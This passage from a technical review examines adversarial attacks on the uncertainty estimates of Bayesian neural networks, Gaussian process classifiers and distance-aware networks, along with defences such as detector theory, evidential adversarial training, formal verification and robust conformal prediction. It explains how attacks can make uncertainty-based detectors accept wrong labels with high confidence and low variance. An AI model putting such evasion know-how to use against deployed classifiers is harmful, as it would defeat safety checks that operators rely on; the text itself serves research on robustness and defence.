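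Real networks also violate the other assumptions. They have finite width, and their loss on new data isn't zero. Their samples come from an approximate posterior, and variational inference often understates uncertainty. Better inference alone is unlikely to make them robust, since the HMC networks also lost almost all their accuracy. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a short HMC run on a small network only approximates the posterior.

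Gal and Smith's theorem requires the model to be uncertain everywhere outside the region of valid images. Attacks search for images where this fails, and one such image within the perturbation budget is enough for an attack to succeed. Gal and Smith's HMC experiment measured average uncertainty on improbable images, which can be high even if such exceptions exist.

### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

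PGD+ lowers uncertainty, but an attacker may want to set it to a chosen level or change a numerical forecast. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* describes two attacks for these purposes. Both need only samples from the model's predictive distribution and the ability to compute gradients.

The point attack moves one summary of the prediction towards a target G*:

minimise ‖E[g(x′, y)] − G*‖² over all x′ within the budget.

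For example, if g encodes the predicted label as a one-hot vector and G* assigns 1/C to each of the C classes, the attack raises the entropy. The gradient is a product of two averages, so the attack estimates each from a separate set of samples to avoid bias.

The distribution attack controls the whole prediction. The attacker chooses a target distribution π_A and minimises KL(π_A ‖ p(y | x′, D)), a measure of how far the model's prediction is from the target. Its gradient contains a ratio of averages over the posterior:

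−E[ E_w ∇p(y | x′, w) / E_w p(y | x′, w) ],

where the outer average is over labels y drawn from π_A. Dividing one sample average by another gives a biased estimate. The attack corrects this by starting with an estimate from a few samples and adding randomly chosen corrections from larger samples, weighted so that the errors cancel on average.

In one experiment, an imaginary winery attacked a BNN that predicts a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements. The winery wanted to double the predicted quality and quadruple its variance. An ℓ2 change of 0.7 to the measurements raised the predicted probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

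A simpler experiment with linear regression shows when an attacker can raise uncertainty. The variance of the prediction is σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x, where σ² is noise that the attacker can't affect and Λ grows with the amount of data. With 1,000 training points and two independent inputs, the second term was so small that the attack had little effect. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.98, the same kind of attack succeeded because the data hardly varied in one direction and the model remained uncertain there. Tanay and Griffin had attributed the tilt of decision boundaries to similar low-variance directions.

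In the paper's experiment with handwritten digits and foreign letters, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 raised the entropy of the digits so much that the network became nearly useless for spotting letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but a change of the same size almost removed the difference between the two groups. Spread evenly over an MNIST-sized image, a change of this size alters each pixel by only 0.018. The network used variational inference and had two hidden layers of ten units, so the exact size may not carry over to larger models, but Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in ResNet-18.

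These attacks assume full access to the model, but some worked with less. In the wine experiment, an attacker who knew the training data but not the network's architecture could change a wine's predicted market value almost as well as one who knew everything. Having only a third of the data weakened the attack, though less than one might expect. Attacks on uncertainty were more fragile in the simple regression problem. An attacker who had different training data and assumed a different prior could not successfully raise the variance at any budget tested.

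## Gaussian process classifiers and hybrid networks under attack

The failures of Bayesian neural networks could be partly due to poor approximations of the posterior. A Gaussian process (GP) allows a cleaner test because its prediction and variance have exact formulas in regression. With a common choice of similarity measure, the variance grows with distance from the training data. That helps against inputs unlike any in the training set, but an attacker may be able to make an input resemble training examples of the wrong class.

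### Variance and distance

A GP predicts similar outputs for similar inputs, and a function called the kernel defines what counts as similar. The studies below mostly use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Let K hold the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, and let k(x) list the similarities between a new input x and each of them. With training labels y and noise of variance σ², the prediction at x has

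mean = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

variance = 1 − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

The 1 is the variance before the model has any data, and the subtracted term is how much the training points reduce it. When x is far from all of them, every entry of k(x) is close to zero, so the variance is close to 1 and the mean is close to 0. With a single noise-free training point and ℓ = 1, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²). This is 0.98 at a distance of 2 and 0.04 at a distance of 0.2.

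The mean depends on the training labels but the variance does not, so an input close to a training point has low variance whichever class that point belongs to. Suppose two training points lie on a line, one at 0 with label 1 and one at 3 with label −1. An attacker who moves an input from 0 to 1.5 reaches the decision boundary, where the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.79, so a detector could catch the attack. If the attacker continues to 2.8, the mean is −0.97 and the variance is only 0.04.

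A GP classifier converts the predicted value, called the latent value, into a probability and averages over the uncertainty in the latent value. The formulas are then approximate, but the variance behaves in much the same way.

### A neural network underneath

Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing, so a deep kernel compares features instead. It uses k(φ(x), φ(x′)), where φ is a neural network. The positions in the example above are then positions in feature space, and the model's robustness depends on how small a change to the image can move its features from 0 to 2.8.

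The linear explanation suggests that the change can be very small. If φ is a single linear feature with 784 weights of magnitude 0.02, changing each pixel by 0.18 in the worst direction moves the feature by 2.8. The GP receives only the features, so it can't distinguish the altered image from a real member of the other class.

### The hybrid of Bradshaw and colleagues

In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) put a GP with an RBF kernel on top of a convolutional network and trained the two together. An exact GP has to invert the kernel matrix K, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training images and so limits the training set to a few thousand images. They therefore summarised the training set with 100 artificial points, whose positions they adjusted during training.

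The GP has one latent function per class. Its output layer, called robustmax, assigns probability 1 − β to the class with the highest latent value and divides β equally among the others. Bradshaw and colleagues usually set β to 0.001. Because the latent values are uncertain, the model averages these probabilities over the distribution of latent values.

On unaltered MNIST digits, the hybrid was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the ordinary network it was based on. Under FGSM, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly with ε than the ordinary network's. But the hybrid made more errors on FGSM examples computed on the ordinary network than on examples computed on itself. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern as a sign of gradient masking.

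Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that this could happen because an RBF kernel creates an island of high probability around each class. FGSM moves the image off its own island, which lowers the probability of the correct class, but its initial direction may not lead to another island. The slope of the kernel supports this explanation. With ℓ = 1, the similarity to a training point changes at a rate of 0.61 per unit of distance when the point is 1 away, but only about 10⁻⁷ when it is 6 away. The gradient can therefore contain almost no information about where the other classes are.

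The most encouraging result was that, on examples transferred from the ordinary network, the hybrid's predictive entropy rose with ε towards 2.30 nats, the entropy of a uniform guess over ten classes. This happened at large perturbations, where FGSM had pushed the images far from the training data, so the test was as mild as the one Goodfellow and colleagues gave their RBF network.

The protection was weaker on CIFAR-10, where FGSM was much more effective against the hybrid. Both the hybrid and the ordinary network were very fragile at small perturbation budgets, though the hybrid did somewhat better.

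The hybrid's uncertainty was clearly useful when the data changed without an attacker, because the hybrid was much less overconfident about its mistakes than the ordinary network. Bradshaw and colleagues tested their MNIST models on photographed house numbers, where the hybrid was 27.6% accurate and the ordinary network 30.4%. The hybrid typically gave the correct digit a probability of 0.12, while the ordinary network gave it 0.01. A uniform guess would give it 0.10.

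### What 381 failed attacks show

Bradshaw and colleagues also ran the CW attack on 1,000 MNIST images. It succeeded on every image against the ordinary networks but failed on 381 against the hybrid. The perturbations that fooled the hybrid had an ℓ2 norm on average 0.529 larger than those for the ordinary network, with pixel values from −1 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed against the hybrid on 207 of 1,000 images, and the norm of the successful perturbations was only 0.071 larger, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

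Each of these failures means that the CW attack stopped searching before it found an adversarial example that existed. The attack looks for the smallest change that works but sets no maximum, so it could in principle turn a 3 into an ordinary picture of a 7, which the hybrid would almost certainly label as a 7.

A likely cause is how Bradshaw and colleagues adapted the attack. The CW attack works on the scores before the softmax, but the hybrid has only a probability distribution for each latent value. They therefore calculated which scores would have produced the hybrid's output probabilities in a softmax. In an ordinary network, this would recover the differences between the original scores. In the hybrid, robustmax never gives a class a probability below β/9, or about 0.0001, so the reconstructed scores level off when the model is certain.

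An attack on an image that the hybrid classifies with great certainty starts with almost no gradient. If the correct class leads its only serious rival by t standard deviations of the difference between their latent values, reducing t from 1 to 0 lowers the difference between the reconstructed scores by 1.67, while reducing t from 6 to 5 lowers it by only 0.003. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that they used the attack's default settings and that tuning might make it more effective. An attacker could also target the latent means directly, which would avoid the flattening caused by robustmax but not the flattening caused by the kernel.

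The longer perturbations are better evidence of robustness than the failures, but the same flat gradients could have made the attack stop farther from the original image than necessary. Showing that an image has no adversarial example within some distance requires a proof, such as the certified bounds that exist for some GPs.

The experiment also provides little evidence about uncertainty. On the images where the attack succeeded, the hybrid still gave the correct class a typical probability of 0.44. These examples lay just past the decision boundary, so they were easy to detect.

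### Thresholds on a plain Gaussian process

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, studied standalone GP classifiers. They expected adversarial examples to lie further from the training data than ordinary inputs and so to have higher variance. To detect them, they measured the latent mean and variance on ordinary test data and rejected any input for which either value fell outside the range covering 95% of those data.

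Grosse and colleagues used four two-class tasks: spam, malicious PDF files, and two pairs of MNIST digits. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the detector rejected. The attack on a few features changes them one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the label changes. For the CW attack, they computed the examples on a neural network that imitates another GP-based model, then transferred them to the classifier.

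| Task | Unaltered | FGSM on the GP, ε = 0.1 | FGSM on the GP, ε = 0.4 | Few features | CW, ℓ2, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1 | 44.6 | 100 | 96.6 | 0 |
| MNIST, 1 or 9 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 100 | 29.8 | 0 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious PDFs | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested |

The detector rejected many altered emails and all of the strongly altered 1s and 9s, but it was useless on the other two tasks. On 3s and 8s, the latent means were around 10⁻⁸ even for unaltered digits. The model gave nearly every image a probability of 0.5, so a threshold could barely separate altered images from unaltered ones.

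Small changes also went mostly undetected in spam classification. With ε = 0.01, FGSM lowered accuracy from 93% to below 70%, and the detector rejected 3.6% of the altered emails, less than half the rate for unaltered ones.

The CW examples were the hardest to detect. They lowered accuracy to between 53% and 62% on the three tasks where Grosse and colleagues tested them, and the detector rejected none. Grosse and colleagues suspect a link with the RBF kernel, which, like the CW attack, measures distance with the ℓ2 norm. If an attack makes only a small ℓ2 change to an input, the input's similarities to the training points stay almost the same, and so does its variance.

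The detector also had an avoidable weakness. On 1s and 9s, the latent means of the CW examples averaged 0.2 in absolute value, compared with 3.5 for ordinary digits, so the CW examples were close to the decision boundary. A range that includes the typical values of both classes presumably also includes the values between them. A check for low confidence would probably have caught many of these examples.

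### High confidence and low uncertainty together

An attacker can get past both checks by including them in the attack. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, pose the problem for a two-class model as

minimise ‖δ‖₂ over all δ with confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x).

Grosse and colleagues used optimisation to find high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples, for which a model has high confidence in the wrong class and low variance. The uncertainty estimates of Bayesian neural networks change too irregularly for this optimisation to work easily, so they ran it on a Gaussian process classifier, which is smoother, and then tried the examples on other models.

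The GP had only 750 training examples per task. The tasks were spam detection and binary classification of two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of Fashion-MNIST items (trousers vs. ankle boots and sandals vs. sneakers). The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at around 0.948.

The condition on uncertainty made the attacker's perturbations only slightly larger. The average perturbation per feature rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s and 8s and from 0.006 to 0.008 for spam, and it stayed at 0.053 for 1s and 9s. The two-point example shows why one would expect this. An input with high confidence in the wrong class usually lies close to that class's training points, where the variance is already low. High variance also pulls the averaged probability towards 0.5, so lowering the variance helps an attack raise confidence.

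Grosse and colleagues describe some of the perturbations as large. Getting images of trousers misclassified as ankle boots, or the reverse, took an average change of 0.194 per feature.

The examples also transferred to other models, clearly lowering the accuracy of an ordinary network, a BNN and a GP trained on other data. On ordinary inputs, the BNN was usually confident when right and uncertain when wrong. But it misclassified many HCLU examples with high confidence and low variance, and was unsure about some that it classified correctly. An operator who accepted only its most certain answers would still have accepted many of the errors.

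Grosse and colleagues compared these results with those for CW examples computed on an ordinary network. The CW examples transferred less well, and the BNN's uncertainty on them looked much as it did on ordinary data. The comparison favours HCLU examples, because the CW attack required the wrong class to lead by only 0.7. In a two-class softmax, that lead gives a probability of 0.67, well below the HCLU attack's target of 0.95.

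Grosse and colleagues conclude from this that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. The evidence is strong for small GPs under white-box attack. The evidence for BNNs comes from a few easy two-class tasks, but the attacker in those tasks needed only a GP trained on similar data and no access to the BNN.

### Changing the length scale

A defender could shorten the length scale so that the GP becomes uncertain closer to its training points. *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process* (Grosse, Smith and Backes, 2018) compared a short and a long length scale on eight tasks, using attacks transferred from other models. The GP did better with the short length scale against one-step attacks, which tend to overshoot into regions without training data, but better with the long one against optimised attacks such as CW. This is because a short length scale makes the decision boundary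 irregular, so in some places a small, well-chosen step crosses it.

Rejecting inputs with a latent mean of zero helped only when the length scale was short. On Drebin, a malware dataset, this rule also reduced accuracy on unaltered programs from 94% to 54.4%.

Grosse and colleagues also proved that a GP that learns can't have one particular guarantee against adversarial examples. The guarantee involves a ball around each training point, small enough to contain no real example of another class. A classifier that gives the point's label inside each ball and rejects everything else has no adversarial examples. For a GP to behave like this, the similarity between any two training points must be zero, so that K is the identity matrix and no point influences predictions near another. If the GP gains anything by combining points, it classifies some inputs outside the balls, where the guarantee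 does not apply. A GP that generalises could still be fairly robust, but its safety would need a different argument.

### Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

Deep kernels can also fail without an attacker. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which an unconstrained network can map out-of-distribution inputs to the same features as training data. The GP then gives these inputs low variance because they are close to the training data in feature space.

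The training objective encourages this because it rewards a good fit and penalises complexity, and a network can do well on both by gathering each class into a tight cluster. A network trained to separate cats from dogs only has to keep the differences between them, and it can discard whatever would distinguish either from an image of a house number.

Distance-aware networks try to prevent this by keeping feature distances in proportion to input distances:

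a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with a > 0.

The lower limit prevents feature collapse, and the upper limit restricts how far a perturbation can move the features. Designers have used several methods to get closer to this:

- Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the class-centre method that Ledda and colleagues attacked, penalises gradients that are too large or too small during training.
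- The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and replaces the last layer with an approximate GP. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) also tests versions that have only one of these two parts.
- Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) is the remedy proposed in the paper on feature collapse. It is a deep kernel GP, like the hybrid of Bradshaw and colleagues, but with a constrained network.

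All three need only one pass through the network. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that, in comparisons without an attacker, SNGP matches deep ensembles on calibration and on detecting inputs unlike the training data, using about as much compute as a single network.

In a deep network, the upper limit can be too loose to ensure protection against adversarial examples. These networks use residual layers, which output x + g(x). If g changes by at most half as much as its input, each layer multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 1.5. Across 12 such layers, the limits are about 0.0002 and 130. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 could then move the features by up to 13, far more than the 2.8 in the two-point example. A trained network may stay well within these limits, but the constraint doesn't ensure it.

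The choice of which distance to preserve also matters. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that such methods depend on a distance between inputs, which for images is usually the distance between pixels. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which still treats feature collapse as an obstacle, assumes a distance that is positive only between inputs with different meanings. Pixel distance lacks this property, since two photographs of the same dog can be far apart in pixels. An adversarial example is close to its original in pixels, so a model that is uncertain only about inputs far from its training data is unlikely to flag it.

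### Attacks on distance-aware networks

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked DUQ, DUE, SNGP and deep ensembles with foreign images. Each model rejects an image if its highest class probability is below a threshold. The attack uses PGD to raise the probability of whichever class the model currently considers most likely, much like the stabilising attack of Ledda and colleagues. The attacker doesn't need a correct label, which is fortunate because a foreign image has none. Choosing the class that is already most likely also keeps the path short. The table shows the share of house-number photographs that models trained on CIFAR-10 rejected:

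| Model | Rejected before the attack | Rejected after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 90% | 2% |
| DUQ | 100% | 13% |
| DUE | 95% | 80% |

SNGP and DUQ became almost useless as filters. Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training did not protect an ensemble, which they attribute to such training covering only perturbed images from the known classes.

DUE's result looks much better, but it needs the same caution as the failed CW attacks on Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid. DUE predicts by random sampling, and Zeng and colleagues had to use a standard technique to pass gradients through the samples. These gradients may be noisy or very small, which could weaken the attack. The rejection rate also depends on how high a model's probabilities can go. If few inputs of any kind reach the threshold, the model rejects most foreign images even when an attack has made them look more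 familiar. A single gradient attack can't distinguish between these explanations.

Ledda and colleagues obtained a similar result for DUQ with their stabilising attack. When they applied it to foreign images mixed with ordinary ones, small perturbations spoiled the uncertainty ranking, but the ranking did not fail completely even at larger budgets. They suggest that foreign images may be hard to move all the way to a class centre. They also note that DUQ is easier to attack than a BNN because it has no random sampling.

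*Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto and colleagues, 2022) reported more favourable results against a weaker attacker. It compared DUQ and SNGP with BNNs, dropout, ensembles and a method that approximates the posterior from the path of training. The attack used ℓ2 PGD to compute adversarial examples on a substitute network, then transferred them to these models. On a toy problem whose data filled the two-dimensional input space, only DUQ and SNGP were reliably uncertain about points far from the training data. On MNIST, where the images occupy a thin part of the input space, all six methods were uncertain about pictures of clothing.

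Penrod and colleagues also built a toy problem with the data on a line in a plane. All the models they tested were about equally vulnerable to perturbations along the line. Ensembles resisted perturbations away from the line better than DUQ, which has only one boundary. The ensemble members drew different boundaries there, so a perturbation that crossed one often failed to cross the others.

They conclude that for natural images, detecting foreign or adversarial inputs through uncertainty is "generally assured", which goes well beyond their evidence. They tested only attacks that used a substitute model to try to change labels, and they left the foreign images unaltered. When Zeng and colleagues altered the foreign images, SNGP accepted 98% of them.

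Such attacks remain rare. In 2024, Ledda and colleagues wrote that only their own earlier study had examined epistemic uncertainty in the context of adversarial robustness. They overlooked work by Grosse and colleagues, among others, but gave a plausible explanation for the scarcity: researchers who specialise in adversarial training seldom use Bayesian models, so few robust models have epistemic uncertainty estimates to attack.

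## What protects an uncertainty estimate against attack

A model that abstains above an uncertainty threshold acts as a detector of adversarial examples. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector has only a limited advantage over a classifier that must label these inputs correctly. Many researchers have assumed that detection is easier because it doesn't require knowing the right label.

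### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr calls a detector robust on an image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every perturbation within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. From such a detector, he builds a classifier for attacks of half the size. Given an input z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
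2. If it rejects z, search for an input within ε/2 of z that it accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach z. Every input within ε/2 of z is then within ε of x, so the detector either rejects it or labels it correctly. The search for an input that the detector accepts within ε/2 of z therefore can't return a wrong label. It always finds one, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Coding theory uses the same argument to show that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

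The classifier is impractical because step 2 has to search a ball of inputs around z, which is intractable for a deep network. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector.

Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector for ε by rejecting any input if the classifier labels some point within ε/2 of it differently. Suppose the classifier is robust at x, and the detector accepts an input at distance ε from x with the wrong label. The classifier would then have to give the same wrong label halfway between the two, which contradicts its robustness at x. The detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy without an attack can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

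This result can be used to check claims about detection. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.7%. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255, counting rejected adversarial examples as successes, would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. That classifier would be slow, but Tramèr argues that this doesn't make it more plausible. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so robust accuracy seems to be limited by data rather than computation, though he acknowledges that nobody knows this for certain.

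Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of at least 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% accuracy at half that budget. Another supposedly withstood ℓ2 changes of 8.9 on MNIST, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. Such figures arose mainly because most of the designers tested only fixed attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* had already bypassed ten detectors, many of which missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use.

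Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* passed because its claimed robust accuracy, 66% at a perturbation size of 8/255, was below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255.

Proven results fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The option to reject inputs therefore roughly doubled the perturbation that the defender could handle at a similar proven accuracy.

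Tramèr's definition counts rejecting a perturbed image as a success for the model, even if the model could have labelled the image correctly. His result therefore applies to attacks that produce wrong labels with low uncertainty. It doesn't apply to attacks that make the model uncertain about a correct label, or to foreign inputs, which have no correct label. A model that must neither mislabel nor reject a perturbed image has to be a robust classifier at the full ε, so the option to reject doesn't help it.

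### Training the uncertainty as well as the label

Ordinary adversarial training penalises wrong labels under attack but doesn't directly control how uncertain the model is. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which tries to keep both stable. The network is a Dirichlet-based model, which outputs an amount of evidence αₖ for each class k. For each training image:

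1. Compute the αs for the unaltered image, and a loss that rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others.
2. Use PGD to find the perturbation that changes the logarithms of the αs the most.
3. Add a penalty for the difference between the logarithms on the unaltered and the perturbed image.

Limiting the change in the logarithms limits the change in everything the operator might watch. If no ln αₖ changes by more than ρ, then each α and their sum change by at most a factor of e^ρ. For example, with α = (90, 10) and ρ = 0.1, the probability of the first class can fall only from 0.90 to 0.88, and the entropy can rise only from 0.325 to 0.366 nats. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 nats would still accept the answer. Such a limit would prevent both confident wrong labels and needless uncertainty about right ones. But training makes the change small only for the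 perturbations that PGD finds, so EV-AT provides no guarantee.

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other adversarial training methods, using the same networks, data and ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. TRADES trains a network to give similar probabilities to an image and its attacked version, and IKL-AT is a more recent method of the same kind. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training, so the network learns to tolerate such shifts.

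They measured selective prediction with the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. This is the number of accepted errors as a share of all inputs, averaged over all coverages. If r is the error rate and A is the chance that a random correct answer is more confident than a random wrong one,

area = r²/2 + r(1 − r)(1 − A).

The area therefore mixes accuracy with the quality of the ranking. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation, and the last two columns follow from the formula.

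| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Area under AutoAttack | Lowest possible area | Ranking score A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 97.5% |
| The same with AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 11.6% | 10.8% | 96.5% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 93.9% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 9.6% | 93.2% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 97.0% |

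IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP are about 4 percentage points more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, but they rank their answers less well. This supports Sournac and colleagues' main finding that a gain in robust accuracy can come with worse uncertainty estimates. EV-AT gets nearly all of the accuracy gain and ranks its answers about as well as plain adversarial training, so its smaller area comes from making fewer errors.

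Much of the benefit also comes from AWP. When AugMix was used as the augmentation instead, EV-AT had an area of 6.7% averaged over unaltered and attacked images. Removing AWP raised the area to 8.2%, slightly worse than the 7.9% of plain adversarial training, which doesn't use AWP either. The attack on the αs in step 2 seems to matter less, since replacing it with an ordinary attack on the label lowered the area to 6.4%.

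The ranking scores look better than they should. By the same formula, plain adversarial training scores only 87% on unaltered images, so an attack appears to improve its ranking. This is probably because AutoAttack's standard program returns the original image when all its attacks fail, so correct answers keep their original confidence, while many of the wrong answers presumably have low confidence. Some confident errors still remained. With AugMix, TRADES with AWP was right on 52% of images under AutoAttack, but an operator who wanted at most 5% errors among accepted answers could accept answers for only 26% of images.

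Sournac and colleagues tested EV-AT with PGD and AutoAttack, which both target the label. An attack that also targets the uncertainty, such as ACE or PGD+, would be a harder test. The noisy and blurred images they also tested belong to the usual classes, so those results don't show whether EV-AT resists foreign inputs made to look familiar. EV-AT makes a prediction in one pass through the network, and the team reports that it takes no more computation than comparable adversarial training.

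### Proven bounds on Bayesian predictions

A proof of robustness doesn't depend on how strong the tested attacks were. According to Bortolussi and colleagues, researchers turned to formal verification of Bayesian neural networks after attacks had easily fooled detectors based on uncertainty. For a Gaussian process, verification bounds the similarity between the perturbed input and each training point, then uses those bounds to bound the prediction.

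Take again the GP with training points at 0 (label 1) and 3 (label −1), with a length scale of 1 and no noise. Its mean at x is

1.011 · [k(x, 0) − k(x, 3)].

If an input lies at 0 and an attacker can move it by up to 1, then after any such move its similarity to the point at 0 is at least 0.607 and its similarity to the point at 3 is at most 0.135. The mean is therefore at least 1.011 × (0.607 − 0.135) = 0.48, so the attacker cannot change the label.

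The same method bounds the variance, and a bound on the variance can cover the failures that a bound on the label leaves out:

- A right label made uncertain: the attacker can raise the variance from 0 to 0.63 by moving the input to −1. If the operator rejects inputs with a variance above 0.5, the attack succeeds even though the label is provably safe.
- A foreign input made to look familiar: an input at −4 can get no closer to the training data than −3, where the variance is still above 0.999. The operator is certain to reject it.
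- A wrong label with low uncertainty: an input at 1.2, on the correct side of the boundary, can reach 2.2. The mean there is −0.64, but the variance is at least 0.46 at every point the attacker can reach on the wrong side of the boundary. An operator with a threshold of 0.4 would never accept the wrong label, though this operator would also reject the unaltered input.

Bounding the input's similarity to each training point separately gives a loose overall bound when there are many training points, because a single perturbation can't produce all the worst cases at once. To tighten the bound, the verifier can split the allowed region into smaller pieces and bound each one. Arno Blaas and colleagues used splitting to bound the probabilities of a Gaussian process (GP) classifier. Luca Cardelli and colleagues bounded the probability that a function drawn from a GP changes too much anywhere in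 a region.

Splitting works best with few inputs. Halving the range of every pixel would divide the region around an MNIST digit into 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so a verifier has to be selective about which ranges it splits or vary only some of the pixels. With a GP hybrid, the verifier must also bound how much the network's features can change within the region. If that bound is loose, the GP's bound will be loose too, even if its formulas are exact.

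For a Bayesian neural network, the verifier has to cover a range of weights as well as a range of inputs. Matthew Wicker and colleagues look for boxes of weights within which every network is safe for all allowed perturbations. The posterior probability of these boxes is a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe.

This can also protect the averaged prediction. Suppose that at least 80% of the posterior gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.9 throughout the allowed region. The averaged probability is then at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In a two-class problem, an attacker therefore can't change the label or raise the entropy above 0.59 nats. For foreign inputs, the entropy should stay high, so the verifier would need a lower bound on it instead.

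Network size is again the obstacle. If the posterior gives each weight an independent normal distribution, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of each weight's mean contains 99.7% of the probability for one weight but only 7% for 1,000 weights. To contain half of the probability for 100,000 weights, the box must extend 4.5 standard deviations either side, and the networks inside it may differ so much that no useful bound covers them all. The verifier can combine many smaller boxes, but this takes more computation.

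### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one label with a confidence. A larger set means more uncertainty, and the method guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. It works with any classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Give each one a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability of its correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
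3. Choose an error rate a, and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, when the scores are in increasing order.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 examples and a = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q = 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For an image whose labels have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

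The guarantee requires the new example to come from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, but it applies only on average over inputs and not to each one.

An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the input after the operator has fixed q. If the attacker lowers the correct label's probability from 0.70 to 0.10, that label's score rises to 0.90 and the set no longer includes it. If another label now has a probability of 0.85, the set contains only that wrong label and looks certain. Sournac and colleagues note that conformal methods may become unreliable under attack.

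One fix is to attack the 99 examples too before computing q. This restores the guarantee if the attacker uses the same attack on new inputs, but not if they use a stronger one.

A more general repair is to find an upper bound M on how much any allowed perturbation can raise a score, and to use q + M as the threshold. The correct label's original score is at most q at least 90% of the time. In those cases, its score after the attack is at most q + M, so the prediction set still contains it.

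This protection makes the sets larger. With q = 0.8 and M = 0.1, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.1. With M = 0.2, it includes every label for every input, so the guarantee holds but the operator learns nothing from it.

Asaf Gendler and colleagues proposed a way to obtain such a limit in 2022. They average the score over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If s̄ is this average, then Φ⁻¹(s̄) changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, whatever the network, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The operator therefore adds ε/σ to the threshold on this scale. With σ = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.8 on the averaged scores:

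| ℓ2 budget | Added to the threshold | New threshold for s̄ | Lowest average probability included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

More noise makes the addition smaller but makes the images harder to classify, which also enlarges the sets. The method runs the network many times for each input. A finite number of runs only estimates the average, so a strict guarantee must also allow for the error in that estimate. A network built so that its scores can't change much when the input changes slightly would provide M directly, without the noisy copies.

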